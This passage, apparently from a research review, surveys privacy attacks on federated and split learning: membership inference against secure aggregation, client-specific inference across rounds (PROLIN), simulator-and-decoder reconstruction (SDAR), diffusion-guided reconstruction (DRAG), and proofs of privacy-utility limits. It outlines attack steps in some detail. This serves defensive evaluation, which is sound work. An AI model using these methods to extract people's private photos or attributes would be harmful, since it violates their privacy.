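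Secure aggregation has almost no effect on accuracy because the masks cancel exactly, so the server gets the same total as it would without them. The only difference comes from rounding the updates to whole numbers before masking, and designers can make the rounding steps as fine as they like.

Masking takes time and data. In Choi and colleagues' tests with a small model of 10,000 weights, each client needed about 7 seconds of computing per round with 100 clients and 38 seconds with 500. If 10% of the 500 clients dropped out, the server needed 330 seconds to remove the leftover masks, compared with 0.2 seconds if none did. Their version pairs each client with a random subset of the others, which cut the client's 38 seconds to about 12 and the server's 330 seconds to about 142. The pairs have to link all the clients into one network, because if a few clients shared masks only among themselves,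 their masks would cancel within that group and reveal its total.

They also tested membership inference on CIFAR-10, using an attacker who intercepts a single client's update. Without masks, 61% to 70% of the images that the attacker labelled as members really were members. With masks, the figure was 49% to 50%. The attacker found almost all the members in both cases, so with masks it must have labelled nearly every image as a member.

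That result confirms that the masks work as intended, but any attack on a single masked update should fail, because the update looks like random numbers. The test did not cover attacks on the total, which a curious server also receives.

### Why a sum can still give a client away

Several studies have assumed that other clients' updates hide each individual update, much as added noise would. Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, examine that assumption by treating the other updates as the noise. From the point of view of client 0, the server receives

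x₀ + (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)

With many clients, the sum in brackets acts as noise that roughly follows a bell curve in each direction. The server tries to tell which of two possible updates, x or x′, client 0 sent. If the two are equally likely, its best guess is right with probability Φ(Δ/2), where Δ is the distance between them in standard deviations of this noise.

The trouble is the number of weights in the model. Adding more clients increases the noise on each weight in proportion to √n. But every weight also gives the server another small clue, and with d weights the clues combine in proportion to √d. When all updates have the same maximum length, Ngo and colleagues show that for the two updates easiest to tell apart,

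Δ ≥ 2√(d / n)

For one of their models, which had 7,850 weights, Δ is at least 18.8 with 89 other clients, so the server can be almost certain which update the client sent. Reducing Δ to 1 would require at least 31,400 other clients in the same round, and the server would still be right 69% of the time. A model with a million weights would need at least four million other clients. Splitting the model into smaller pieces and summing each piece separately doesn't help, because the server can combine the information from all the pieces.

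Their experiments support this. On census records, with a model of only 210 weights and 60 to 90 clients per round, both error rates were as low as 0.5%. On handwritten digits, with the larger model, they were even lower. Describing what the server could do in terms of differential privacy would require a δ of more than 0.1, even with ε = 7.

Despite the paper's title, this test is harder for the mask than ordinary membership inference. The server knows both possible updates in full, and the experimenters chose the most distinguishable pair from 1,000 or 5,000 candidates. Two updates from the same phone, one trained with a certain photo and the other without it, would be much more alike. The results rule out a strong guarantee for every possible update, but they do not show how often a server could detect one photo.

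*United We Defend* tested four attacks on the average of a group of clients' models instead of on a single client's model. For clients without any other protection, averaging weakened most of the attacks but did not stop them. The attacks' AUCs on CIFAR-100 were between 0.60 and 0.70, compared with 0.65 to 0.89 for individual models. The attack based on errors over time did no worse against the average, and found 13% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

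### Combining sums from different rounds

If the sum of client updates leaks information about individual records, the server can learn that someone in the group trained on a particular photo. It may also be able to work out who, because different clients take part in different rounds. Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz (2023) use this variation in *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*.

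Suppose the server can score updates so that a higher score suggests a client trained on a certain photo. If the score is linear, the score of a sum of updates equals the sum of their individual scores. In one round, phones 1 and 2 have a combined score of 9. In another, phones 1 and 3 score 8, and in a third, phones 2 and 3 score 3. If each phone's score stays the same across rounds, the scores must be 7 for phone 1, 2 for phone 2 and 1 for phone 3, so phone 1 probably has the photo.

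Real scores change from round to round, so the server needs more rounds and a statistical fit. The method, PROLIN, works like this:

1. In each round, the server uses its own auxiliary data to produce some updates that include the target photo and some that do not.
2. It trains a classifier to tell them apart. The linear part of the classifier provides the score.
3. It applies this score to the real total from each round and estimates each client's average score by regression. Rounds with a better classifier count for more.
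4. It then finds the combination of "has the photo" and "does not have the photo" across all clients that best fits the totals.

An earlier method tried to reconstruct every client's complete average update before looking for the photo. It had to estimate every weight separately, and the errors accumulated. PROLIN estimates only one or a few numbers per client, and Kerkouche and colleagues found that it inferred membership more accurately. On handwritten digits, the scores with and without the photo were well separated early in training but overlapped more later, as the gradients shrank.

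The server can do this without breaking any rule, and the clients cannot detect it. The server needs only the totals, a list of who took part in each round, and data similar to the clients'. However, the equations can separate the clients only if the groups change between rounds. If the same hospitals took part in every round, the server could not use this method to tell which one had the record.

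In 2022, Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese showed in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* that a malicious server can manipulate the models it sends out so that the total reveals an individual client's update. The cryptography still works as designed, so larger groups or stronger encryption would not stop the attack. Kerkouche and colleagues point to protocols that let clients verify what the server has done. These need extra computing but don't reduce the model's accuracy.

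### Adding noise to the sum

Differential privacy can give the total a privacy guarantee that other clients' updates cannot provide. Each client caps the length of its update and adds a little noise before applying the cancelling masks. The masks disappear in the total, but the noise remains. Unlike other clients' updates, this noise has a known strength in every direction, so designers can calculate an ε that holds against every attack on the total. They still have to add up the privacy loss over all the rounds, a requirement that also limits methods such as PROLIN.

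Secure aggregation lets each client add much less of this noise for the same guarantee. Suppose 100 clients take part and the guarantee requires noise with a standard deviation of 10. If the server could see each update separately, every client would have to add that much, and the noise in the total would have a standard deviation of 10 × √100 = 100. If the server sees only the total, each client can add noise with a standard deviation of 1, which gives the total the required 1 × √100 = 10.

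The reduced noise is enough only if the server sees just the sum of the clients' updates. If a malicious server isolates one client's update, that update carries only a tenth of the required noise. Clients that leave out their share of the noise, or reveal it to the server, weaken everyone's protection. Smaller groups also benefit less, and ten hospitals would reduce the noise by a factor of only about three. According to Kerkouche and colleagues, the effect on accuracy is one reason many companies are reluctant to use differential privacy when only a few of them train a model together.

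When all ten clients in *United We Defend* trained with DP-SGD but without a secure sum, accuracy fell from 46% to about 30%. The AUC of the FedMIA-II attack dropped from 0.82 to 0.53, but SeqMIA's rose from 0.89 to 0.98, and it found 47% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Differential privacy limits the share of members found to about e^ε times the false-positive rate, so the ε for a single record must have been above 6. That guarantee was too weak to stop SeqMIA, even though the model lost about a third of its accuracy. With a secure sum, the same guarantee would need less noise, but lowering ε to a useful level would need more.

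### Protecting labels in vertical federated learning

Cancelling masks hide updates that the server adds together. In vertical federated learning, each party holds different features and the parties' layers feed into one another, so there is no simple sum in which the masks could cancel. Often only one party has the labels. If a bank and an online shop train a model together, for example, only the bank may know which customers repaid their loans. As the shop's layers learn to help predict repayment, their outputs begin to separate customers who repaid from those who did not. If the shop knows the repayment history of a few customers, it could use their data to train its own final layer and guess the labels of all the others.

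*VMask*, a method from 2025, hides some of the shop's layers from the shop itself by using secret sharing, which splits each weight into random pieces. On the same clock of 100 numbers, the parties could split a weight of 7 into 61 and 46, which add up to 107 and wrap around to 7. Either piece alone reveals nothing about the weight. The parties can compute with the pieces and combine the results, so the model works almost as if the weights were whole, but the shop no longer has a complete set of layers to build on.

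Computing with split weights is slow, so *VMask* applies it only to selected layers. Stronger protection therefore mainly adds computing and communication, as secure aggregation does, rather than making the model less accurate.

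## Do masks hold against an attacker who adapts to them?

Secure aggregation uses fresh random masks, so an attacker who studies many masked updates gets no better at reading the next one. But most masks on activations are fixed functions, and an attacker can collect their outputs and train a model on them. Many of the tests described so far don't include this attacker.

### The attacker who comes afterwards

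Adversarial training produces its own attack score because it already includes a stand-in attacker, but that score can be misleading. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained text classifiers to hide demographic attributes of a text's author. By the end of training, the stand-in did no better than chance. A new classifier, trained on the finished encodings of the same texts, inferred the attributes substantially better than chance across several tasks, attributes and datasets. The later attacker has an advantage because the mask has stopped changing.

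Singh and colleagues found the same problem with DISCO and the two earlier adversarial methods they compared it with. All three stand-in attackers performed near chance by the end, and only tests with new attackers showed that some masks leaked more than others.

The differences were largest on CIFAR-10, where the new attackers scored 22% against DISCO, 53% against Kim and colleagues' method and 36% against Roy and Boddeti's. According to the paper, the private attribute was whether a picture showed a living thing, but 22% would be far below the 50% expected from random guessing. The paper's description probably swaps the task and the attribute, and the attacker was trying to name one of ten classes. A server that knows only whether a picture shows a living thing can name the class 20% of the time, so DISCO leaked little more than the task required. Kim and colleagues' method leaked much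 more, which its stand-in did not reveal.

*Informationally Compressive Anonymization* points out that an attacker cannot retrain on masked records alone, because retraining also requires the private attribute for some of those records and a way to match the two. *PrivTune* (2025) describes an attacker who uses their own labelled dataset instead. This attack works best when every phone uses the same mask, which is not the case in PriMask.

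### Copying the client from outside

The server may not even need to run photos through the client's layers. Zhu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, designed SDAR for an honest-but-curious server that sees only what split learning normally sends it. The server also has photos of its own, similar to the private ones but not overlapping with them. While training goes on as usual, it does the following:

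1. It runs its own photos through a simulator, a network that stands in for the client's layers, and then through its real layers. It adjusts only the simulator, so that the predictions match the labels.
2. It trains a decoder to rebuild its own photos from the simulator's activations.
3. It feeds the client's activations to the decoder, which produces a guess at the private photos.

The server's layers were trained on the client's activations, so the simulator has to produce similar activations to get the labels right. But this alone gives poor results, because the simulator overfits to the server's photos and the decoder learns to decode only the simulator's activations, not the client's.

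SDAR therefore adds two discriminators, networks that try to tell real examples from imitations. One compares the simulator's activations with the client's. The simulator trains to fool it by minimising

L = L_task + λ × (−log D(simulator(x′)))

where x′ is one of the server's photos, and D is the probability the discriminator gives to the activations having come from the client. The other discriminator compares images decoded from the client's activations with real photos, and the decoder trains to fool that one.

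Zhu and colleagues tested the attack, SDAR, on CIFAR-10 with the client running seven of the nine blocks of a ResNet-20. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the mean squared error of the rebuilt images was 0.021. PCAT, an earlier attack without discriminators, recovered almost nothing at this depth: its error was 0.057, and filling every image with the average colour would give about 0.06. Most of SDAR's improvement came from the first discriminator, since removing it raised the error to 0.058. SDAR still worked when the server had only a twentieth as many photos as the client (0.030) or did not know the design of the client's layers (0.026).

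### Why the copy inherits the mask

Zhu and colleagues then tried three defences. Dropout switches off random activations during training, and regularisation penalises large weights. Decorrelation is NoPeek's method, which penalises activations that depend strongly on the photo. These are some of the results on CIFAR-100, again with the cut after the seventh block:

| Defence | Setting | Reconstruction error | Training accuracy |
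|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.022 | 96.3% |
| Dropout | 0.4 | 0.024 | 86.1% |
| Dropout | 0.8 | 0.025 | 40.2% |
| Decorrelation | 0.2 | 0.031 | 94.8% |
| Decorrelation | 0.4 | 0.041 | 94.3% |
| Decorrelation | 0.8 | 0.043 | 74.6% |

Regularisation made no clear difference on CIFAR-10. The error stayed between 0.021 and 0.023 at every strength tested, and the paper gives no accuracy figures for regularisation.

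All three defences are rules for training a network, so the server can apply the same rule when training its simulator. For example, Zhu and colleagues added the decorrelation penalty to the simulator's loss. The simulator's activations then carry much the same mask as the client's, and the discriminator pushes the two sets of activations closer together. Because the decoder trains on masked activations from the start, it learns to use whatever information the mask leaves in them, and the mask protects only the information it destroys.

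A secret is harder for an attacker to imitate if it changes with every record. Chen and colleagues' imitation attacks on MixGuard had limited success, which they attribute to the attacker's random matrices not matching the client's.

Zhu and colleagues are too harsh on decorrelation when they conclude that none of the three defences is viable. Filling every CIFAR-100 image with the average colour would give an error of about 0.07. A decorrelation setting of 0.4 removed about 40% of the attack's improvement over that guess, while training accuracy fell by only two points. Raising the setting to 0.8 lowered training accuracy by another 20 points and changed the error by less than it varied between runs. The effect on accuracy for new photos is unknown, because Zhu and colleagues report accuracy only on the training photos.

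### Using a model that knows what photos look like

The attack in *DRAG* targets split inference and assumes the server knows the client's weights. This is realistic when an app uses a public image encoder such as CLIP or DINOv2. The attack relies on Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that generates images by removing noise step by step and has therefore learned what photos usually look like.

The attack starts from pure noise. At each step the diffusion model estimates a clean image, and the attacker runs this image through the client's layers. The attacker compares the result with the activations the client sent, then adjusts the image to bring the two closer. The diffusion model keeps the image realistic while the comparison steers it towards the private photo.

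The researchers trained the encoders with DISCO or NoPeek and cut them after the last of their twelve layers. These results are for the strongest setting of each mask. Both similarity scores equal 1 for a perfect copy. The first compares the two images' structure, and the second compares their content as another neural network represents it.

| Encoder | Mask | ImageNet accuracy | Structure | Content |
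|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | 79.9% | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| CLIP | DISCO, attack not adapted | 78.0% | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| CLIP | DISCO, attack adapted | 78.0% | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| CLIP | NoPeek | 77.9% | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| DINOv2 | None | 83.8% | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| DINOv2 | DISCO, attack not adapted | 82.9% | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| DINOv2 | DISCO, attack adapted | 82.9% | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| DINOv2 | NoPeek | 83.2% | 0.50 | 0.91 |

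The adaptation to DISCO was small and needed no retraining. DISCO had set half of the channels to zero, and the original attack needlessly searched for an image that would produce those zeros. The adapted attack ignores channels with unusually small values, which removed nearly all of DISCO's protection on DINOv2. As Singh and colleagues describe it, their own search for a matching image also compares all the channels, which may partly explain why it did worse against DISCO than a trained decoder.

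Both masks kept accuracy within about two points of the original, but they weakened the attack without stopping it. GLASS, an older attack that uses another type of image generator, scored 0.20 for structure against NoPeek on CLIP. It scored only 0.24 with no mask, so it could not have shown whether the mask had any effect. In *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025) say that earlier attacks worked only on shallow, simple networks and small images.

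The researchers also tried shuffling. Encoders of this type divide a photo into patches and produce a list of numbers for each. A classifier does not need to know the order of the patches, so the client can shuffle them with almost no effect on classification. But the numbers still contain traces of each patch's position. A small network put 21% of the patches in exactly the right place, compared with about 0.5% by chance. Some of the images rebuilt with its help still showed the main features of the originals, though the paper gives only example pictures of this and no scores.

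These tests used only ten photos from each of three datasets, so small differences in the table mean little. The attack also depends on a suitable diffusion model. The structure score for unmasked CLIP activations fell from 0.67 to 0.40 with a diffusion model trained on photos of bedrooms.

### If the server cannot rebuild the photo, is gender safe?

Suppose a phone blurs a face photo of 64 × 64 pixels by dividing it into 16 squares and sending only the average brightness of each. The server receives 16 numbers instead of 4,096. If brightness within a square typically varies by 0.2 around its average, even the best reconstruction has a mean squared error of about 0.04. If success requires an error below 0.02, reconstruction fails every time.

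Suppose long hair darkens the two squares beside the neck for 80% of women and 20% of men. If there are equal numbers of women and men, a server that uses only those squares guesses gender correctly 80% of the time, an advantage of 0.6. The mask completely blocks reconstruction by this measure but barely hinders attribute inference.

A mask that lets the server rebuild a photo accurately also exposes whatever the photo shows, since the server can run a gender classifier, for example, on the result. A sharp reconstruction may not be accurate, though, because a diffusion model can fill in a convincing face that belongs to nobody, perhaps of the wrong gender.

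Pixel error is a poor guide even to what a rebuilt image shows. *What Your Features Reveal* (2025) compares several attacks on a ResNet-50 protected by noise and NoPeek. The FIA-Align attack rebuilt pixels much more accurately than SG-DIP (26.1 against 21.7 decibels, where higher is better), yet the class was recognisable in 38% of FIA-Align's images and 53% of SG-DIP's.

An attack's measured success also depends on which network is used to identify the rebuilt faces. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, rebuilt faces from trained face classifiers, a different setting from split learning. For one classifier, a standard network recognised the right person in 43% of the rebuilt faces, compared with 90% of the same images for a network trained to rely on more visible features.

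Text can leak properties in a similar way. Politis and Pappas re-examined seven masks that added noise to a language model's activations or rounded them coarsely, and found that an attacker could still estimate how much of a text was punctuation. The estimates' correlation with the truth exceeded the baseline by 0.79 to 0.89, while the designers had set a limit of 0.02. The amount of punctuation is rarely sensitive, but the result shows that a general property of a text can survive such masks.

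So the SDAR and DRAG results suggest that attributes are at risk where the attacks succeed, but are weak evidence that attributes are safe where they fail. Neither study tested whether an attacker could infer a private attribute such as gender. The closest result is from SDAR's attack on U-shaped split learning, which recovered the private labels of about 98% of CIFAR-10 photos when no mask was used. But a label is what the network learns to predict, so it should be easier to recover than an unrelated attribute. The DISCO masks tested in *DRAG* were also trained to prevent reconstruction, not to hide gender.

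In split learning, but not in split inference, a recognisable reconstruction also reveals membership. Membership can still leak when reconstruction fails, because a membership attacker already has the photo and only has to check whether it was in the training data.

### What a fair test needs

A mask should be tested against an attacker who trains on masked outputs after the mask is final and tries several methods and settings. Smith and colleagues changed only the loss function and learning rate of a standard attack. Against the defence NegLS, the share of rebuilt faces that showed the right person rose from 10.5% to 69.2%. Against another defence, TL-DMI, it rose from 15.1% to 45.9%, so NegLS was the safer of the two under the standard attack but not under the adapted one.

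Researchers should also check that the attack works. Politis and Pappas require an attack to find a leak in unprotected outputs and to find nothing when the labels are shuffled. In one series of experiments, only 4 of 24 attacks passed, and those four found leaks in 13 of the 19 systems tested. The other 20 attacks could not show that any mask was safe.

Tests of a mask should give the attacker everything the server receives. In the experiment mentioned earlier, where the activations passed a privacy test but the gradients did not, the client had hidden real text among decoys. The decoys did not affect the client's loss, so their gradients were exactly zero, and the server could tell the real text from the decoys in all 4,096 batches inspected in each run. Capping the gradients and adding noise stopped this leak and raised the prediction loss by about 0.01 nats.

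Average accuracy can mislead for attribute inference just as it does for membership inference. If a mask hides gender perfectly except for the 5% of people who have beards, the attack is right only 52.5% of the time overall but is right about every person with a beard.

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) show in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* that even the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate can hide a membership leak that affects one person. They imagine a "defence" that publishes whether one person is in the training data and reveals nothing about anyone else. In a test on 50,000 records, an attacker who wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members can find at most 0.102% of members, so the defence passes even though it completely exposes that person's membership. They therefore insert canaries, unusual records that imitate the most vulnerable ones, and measure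 the attack on those alone. When they used canaries and adapted attacks to re-test five defences for ordinary, centralised training, they found that earlier evaluations had underestimated the leakage by about a factor of ten.

Researchers should repeat both the training of the mask and the attack, because the results of either can vary by chance. In Zhu and colleagues' repeated runs, light dropout made no measurable difference. The attacker's error fell from 0.0220 to 0.0212, a change smaller than the spread of 0.0013 between runs without dropout. With a single run, dropout might have seemed to help the attacker.

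Masks can be compared fairly only if they leave the system equally useful. Otherwise the most destructive mask looks best. One version of Higgins and colleagues' mask, for example, often reduced both the attacker and the server to guessing. In *DRAG*, the strongest settings of DISCO and NoPeek happen to leave CLIP with almost the same accuracy, and the adapted attack's structure scores are almost the same too. On DINOv2, NoPeek protects better by that measure and keeps slightly more accuracy.

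The same rule applies to comparisons with differential privacy. Aerni and colleagues studied five defences that all reached at least 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but none of the original papers had compared its defence with a DP-SGD baseline above 80%. They tuned DP-SGD to match the defences' accuracy. This left too little noise for a meaningful formal guarantee, but DP-SGD still resisted their attacks better than all five defences.

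## Is the loss of utility unavoidable?

Most of the masks in these tests reduced accuracy somewhat, but a test cannot show whether a better mask would have avoided the loss. Proofs answer part of this question for attribute inference.

### When the task overlaps with the secret

Suppose a test set contains 200 photos, and the women in it smile more often than the men:

| | Smiling | Not smiling |
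|---|---|---|
| Women | 60 | 40 |
| Men | 40 | 60 |

If the activations contain no information about gender, neither do the server's predictions, so the server has to label the same share of women and men as smiling. If it labels 50 of each as smiling, it is wrong about at least 10 women and 10 men. If it labels 60 of each, it can be right about every woman but is wrong about at least 20 men. Every choice leads to at least 20 mistakes, so a mask that fully hides gender cannot keep smile accuracy above 90%.

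Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved the general rule while studying fairness:

error rate for women + error rate for men ≥ difference between their smile rates

Here the smiling rates of women and men differ by 20 percentage points. If the rates were equal, the limit would be zero, and this argument would not rule out a mask that loses no utility.

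Real masks often hide an attribute only partly. *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*, by Zhao, Chi and colleagues, covers this case. Let a be the best attacker's advantage, which they define as the share of women the attacker labels "woman" minus the share of men it labels "woman". Then

error rate for women + error rate for men ≥ ½ (d − √a)²

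where d is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two smile rates. This distance is 0 if the rates are equal and 1 if one group always smiles and the other never does. The bound applies as long as a is no larger than d².

In the example d is about 0.17, so even with a = 0 the bound only requires the two error rates to add up to at least 1.5 points, which is correct but far weaker than the 20 points above. Zhao and Gordon's argument also extends to partial hiding, where it gives a lower limit of 20 points minus a. If a mask leaves the attacker an advantage of 0.05, the error rates must still add up to at least 15 points.

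Zhao, Chi and colleagues list how often each attribute occurs with each task label in US census records and UTKFace photos. Applying the simpler rule to their counts gives these limits:

| Task | Attribute to hide | Difference between groups | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 | Gender | 19.9 points | 93.5% |
| Income over $50,000 | Over 35 or not | 23.3 points | 89.4% |
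| Income over $50,000 | Education | 16.7 points | 92.4% |
| Gender, from a face | White or not | 3.6 points | 98.5% |
| Gender, from a face | Over 35 or not | 18.4 points | 93.3% |

These limits are based on a model that would otherwise be perfect. Without a mask, the income model was right only about 85% of the time, which is already below all three of its limits. A mask could therefore hide an attribute without adding errors, if it can rearrange the errors the model already makes.

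The experiments seem to support this. When Zhao, Chi and colleagues trained a mask adversarially to hide gender, accuracy in predicting income fell only from 85.0% to 84.8%, while the attack's accuracy fell from 74.1% to 66.3%, just below the 67.5% achieved by always guessing "man". When the mask hid age instead, income accuracy stayed at 84.7% and the attack's accuracy fell from 71.9% to 54.2%, about the level of a blind guess.

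These attack scores probably understate the leak. Most people in both income groups are men, so an attacker who knew everyone's true income would still do best by always guessing "man", and the leak would not show up in the attacker's accuracy. For age, an attacker who knew only the true incomes would be right 59.2% of the time. Income predictions that are right 84.7% of the time should carry some of that information about age, yet the attack found none. The attack also seems to have used the stand-in attacker from training, which is often too weak.

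### Can an output reveal the task and nothing else?

A more ambitious aim than hiding one attribute is to send the server an output that reveals only whether the person is smiling. This is similar to a long-standing rule in security engineering, the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access it needs for its job. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, by Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, turns this idea into a precise requirement and proves that it conflicts with accuracy.

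They measure utility as the gain over a blind guess:

utility = log₂ (accuracy using the output / accuracy of a blind guess)

As with smiles and open mouths, a server that learns the task label also learns something about whatever is correlated with it. Stadler and colleagues call this the fundamental leakage of the task, and they don't count it against the mask. For a private attribute S, they count only what the output adds:

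leakage = log₂ (best attacker's accuracy on S using the output and the label / best accuracy on S using the label alone)

An output satisfies their principle at level γ if this leakage is at most γ for every possible attribute. An attribute can be anything that depends on the photo and its label, even if it is partly random.

The proof also assumes that, for every photo, every label has some chance of being correct. This is plausible for smiles, because people disagree about what counts as a smile. Under this assumption, an output whose utility is greater than γ cannot satisfy the principle at level γ. The result holds for any network and any training method.

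For example, suppose the activations raise the accuracy of predicting smiles from 50% to 87%, a factor of 1.74, or 0.80 bits. Then there must be some attribute that an attacker can guess at least 1.74 times as accurately with the activations as with the smile label alone.

### Which attribute has to leak?

The attribute may be one that nobody would think of hiding. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of photo, and annotators label one "smiling" 90% of the time and the other "not smiling" 90% of the time. The phone sends only a single yes or no to indicate which kind it has. The server can then guess the label correctly 90% of the time, which is 1.8 times as often as without the message, a gain of 0.85 bits.

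Now define an attribute that is a number from 0 to 9. It is 0 if the annotator gave the photo the unusual label for its kind, and otherwise a random number from 1 to 9. Each number comes up 10% of the time whatever the label, so an attacker who knows only the label is right 10% of the time. An attacker who also sees the phone's message can tell when the label is unusual, and answers 0. In all other cases the attacker picks a number from 1 to 9 and is right one time in nine. Overall, the attacker is right

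10% + 90% / 9 = 20%

of the time. That is a gain of 2 times, or 1 bit, which is more than the task's 0.85 bits.

The construction in the paper's proof similarly splits common cases into random sub-cases until they are as hard to guess as the rarest one. The example shows how strict the principle is. The phone violated it even though it sent only its best answer to the server's question, so a violation is weak evidence of harm.

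The measure also makes small leaks look large, because it counts going from 10% to 20% the same as going from 50% to 100%. If we instead measure advantage over guessing, the attacker in the example scores only 0.11, while the server scores 0.8 on its task.

The conflict also depends on the assumption about labels. Stadler and colleagues also prove that if the photo fully determines the label, the phone can send the label itself, which gives perfect accuracy and leaks nothing beyond the label. One such task is checking whether a number on a form is above a threshold. But if even one label in a million is wrong at random, the assumption holds and the conflict returns in full. In the example, the attribute would then have a million possible values, and the message would raise the attacker's accuracy from 0.0001% to 0.0002%. So the theorem can fully apply even when the practical risk is close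 to zero.

### Twelve face attributes

The theorem doesn't identify a real attribute at risk, so the experiments matter more than experiments usually do alongside a proof. Stadler and colleagues used 13,143 face photos with yes-or-no labels such as "smiling", "attractive", "male" and "pale skin". They chose 12 subjective attributes, trained a network to predict each in turn, and tried to infer the other attributes from the activations of the network's last hidden layer. The attacker had a fifth of the photos, with labels, and trained a new classifier on the activations.

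For each of the 12 tasks, the attacker's gain on at least one other attribute exceeded the network's gain on its own task. For instance, a network trained to recognise smiles exposed whether the person was white, and one trained to recognise oval faces revealed a lot about gender.

They then trained each network adversarially to hide its most exposed attribute. This reduced that attribute's leakage, but the leakage of another rose. In every case, the attacker could still find an attribute with a larger gain than the task. They found the same conflict in hospital records, and when the attacker saw gradients instead of activations.

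These attributes are ordinary and some are sensitive, so the problem is not confined to artificial ones. However, the comparison sets a low bar for the attacker on some tasks. If 80% of people share the same task label, even a perfect network is only 1.25 times as accurate as a blind guess, and an attacker exceeds that ratio by guessing an evenly split binary attribute with 63% accuracy. The tests also covered only ordinary training and adversarial masks. A mask that reduces the activations to a single number, like the one in *Unsupervised Information Obfuscation for Split Inference of Neural Networks*, might expose far less about all 12 attributes, although the theorem would still apply to it.

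The experiments also show that fundamental leakage can be surprising. The labels "attractive" and "male" have a correlation of −0.31 in these photos, so someone who agrees to an attractiveness rating also reveals something about their gender. Stadler and colleagues suggest that companies measure such leaks and tell users about them.

### Is this cheaper than differential privacy?

Researchers had hoped that least-privilege outputs would protect people with less loss of utility than noise causes. Stadler and colleagues prove that any output with local differential privacy also satisfies their least-privilege principle. Under local differential privacy, a message is at most e^ε times as likely for one photo as for another. Seeing the message can therefore multiply an attacker's chance of guessing any attribute by at most e^ε, and the same limit applies to the smile task.

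They conclude that their principle preserves no more utility than local differential privacy. This goes further than the proof, which shows that local differential privacy is at least as demanding, not that the two lose the same amount of utility. With a cap of 2 times (ε = 0.69 or γ = 1), the phone that sends one yes or no satisfies the least-privilege version, because a message with two possible values can at most double an attacker's accuracy. Its server is right 90% of the time. Under local differential privacy with the same cap, the server could tell the two kinds of photo apart at most two-thirds of the time. Least privilege can therefore preserve much more utility, but it protects less, because it limits an average over the population rather than the risk to the most exposed person.

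### Why one attribute can still be cheap to hide

None of this contradicts the results of masks such as DISCO, which hid one chosen attribute while reducing accuracy by less than a percentage point. The least-privilege theorem implies that some information leaks, but that information need not include a particular attribute such as gender. Whether gender has to leak depends on how closely it is related to the task, as in the table of smiles.

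*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) shows that a mask that completely removes an attribute A from an input X can preserve at most H(X|A) of the information in X, which is the uncertainty about X that remains once A is known. If a photo carries 1,000 bits of information and fully determines the person's gender, which accounts for one bit, up to 999 bits can remain. For some data, no mask can reach this limit. The limit also covers all information about the photo, not just what the task needs, so a masked photo could keep 999 bits and still be useless for a task whose answer is the lost bit.

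A company that can name the few attributes that matter may still find a mask that barely reduces utility, but it also has to test the mask against other attributes.

### Hiding membership has a different price

The overlap between smiles and gender does not affect membership inference, which depends on how the model was trained. In principle, a model could learn every pattern in smiles that holds across the population without revealing whose photos it was trained on.

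*A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (2026) cites a 2020 proof by Feldman that a model must memorise individual records to reach near-optimal accuracy when the data have a long tail of rare cases. For example, if only one training photo shows an unusual kind of smile, the model has to remember that photo to recognise that smile in other photos.

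Voitovych, Haghifam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Dichotomy Between Privacy and Traceability in $\ell_p$ Stochastic Convex Optimization*, look for the point at which membership has to leak. They study convex problems, in which the error has no misleading local minima, and measure how much worse a model is than the best possible one. With n records and d weights, leaving out constants and logarithms, the excess error in the standard version is about

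1/√n for ordinary training, and 1/√n + √d / (εn) with differential privacy

Some problems provably have a sharp divide at the private error. Any method that gets clearly below that error, without using more data than it needs, lets an attacker identify a constant fraction of the training records. Above it, some methods expose none of the records.

With a million weights and ε = 1, the extra error term for privacy is 0.1 for 10,000 records, ten times the ordinary error of 0.01. For 100 million records, it is 0.00001, a tenth of the ordinary error. More data can therefore reduce the utility lost by hiding membership, but it does not change how often women and men smile.

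The divide doesn't exist everywhere. For classifiers of limited complexity, Voitovych and colleagues show that exposure can be limited to a small fraction of a large training set, even in some cases where no differentially private method can learn the task. Neither result covers deep networks directly, because training them is not a convex problem.

An attacker may not even need the model. Yueksel (2026), in *An Accuracy–Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information*, considers one who sees only the difference between a model's errors on two records, one of which was in the training set. For a class of convex problems with many weights and no more training data than necessary, every accurate method leaks a constant fraction of a bit per pair in the worst case. Adding Gaussian noise to the differences divides the leak by roughly

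1 + (noise / excess error)²

Noise ten times as large as the model's excess error reduces the leak by a factor of about 100. This is encouraging for clients that share only predictions, but the proof determines the size of the leak only to within a factor of more than 10,000.

### Scoring privacy and utility together

The proofs set limits, but a company still has to choose a mask. *A Framework for Evaluating Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Vertical Federated Learning* (Kang, Luo and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to compare masks. In the earlier example of the bank and the online shop, the bank masks the gradients it sends the shop during training so that the shop cannot infer which customers repaid their loans.

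The framework uses two numbers, both usually in points of AUC or accuracy. The leak is the attack's score minus what the attacker could achieve without the output. The loss is the fall in the model's own score. Each earns a mark:

| Mark | Leak | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Up to 5 points | Up to 0.5 points |
| 4 | 5–10 | 0.5–1 |
| 3 | 10–15 | 1–2 |
| 2 | 15–20 | 2–4 |
| 1 | 20–25 | 4–6 |
| 0 | Over 25 | Over 6 |

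Kang and colleagues score each mask by the lower of its privacy and utility marks, so strong privacy cannot make up for a useless model. They measure leakage using the most successful attack in a group, test each mask at several strengths, and report its best score.

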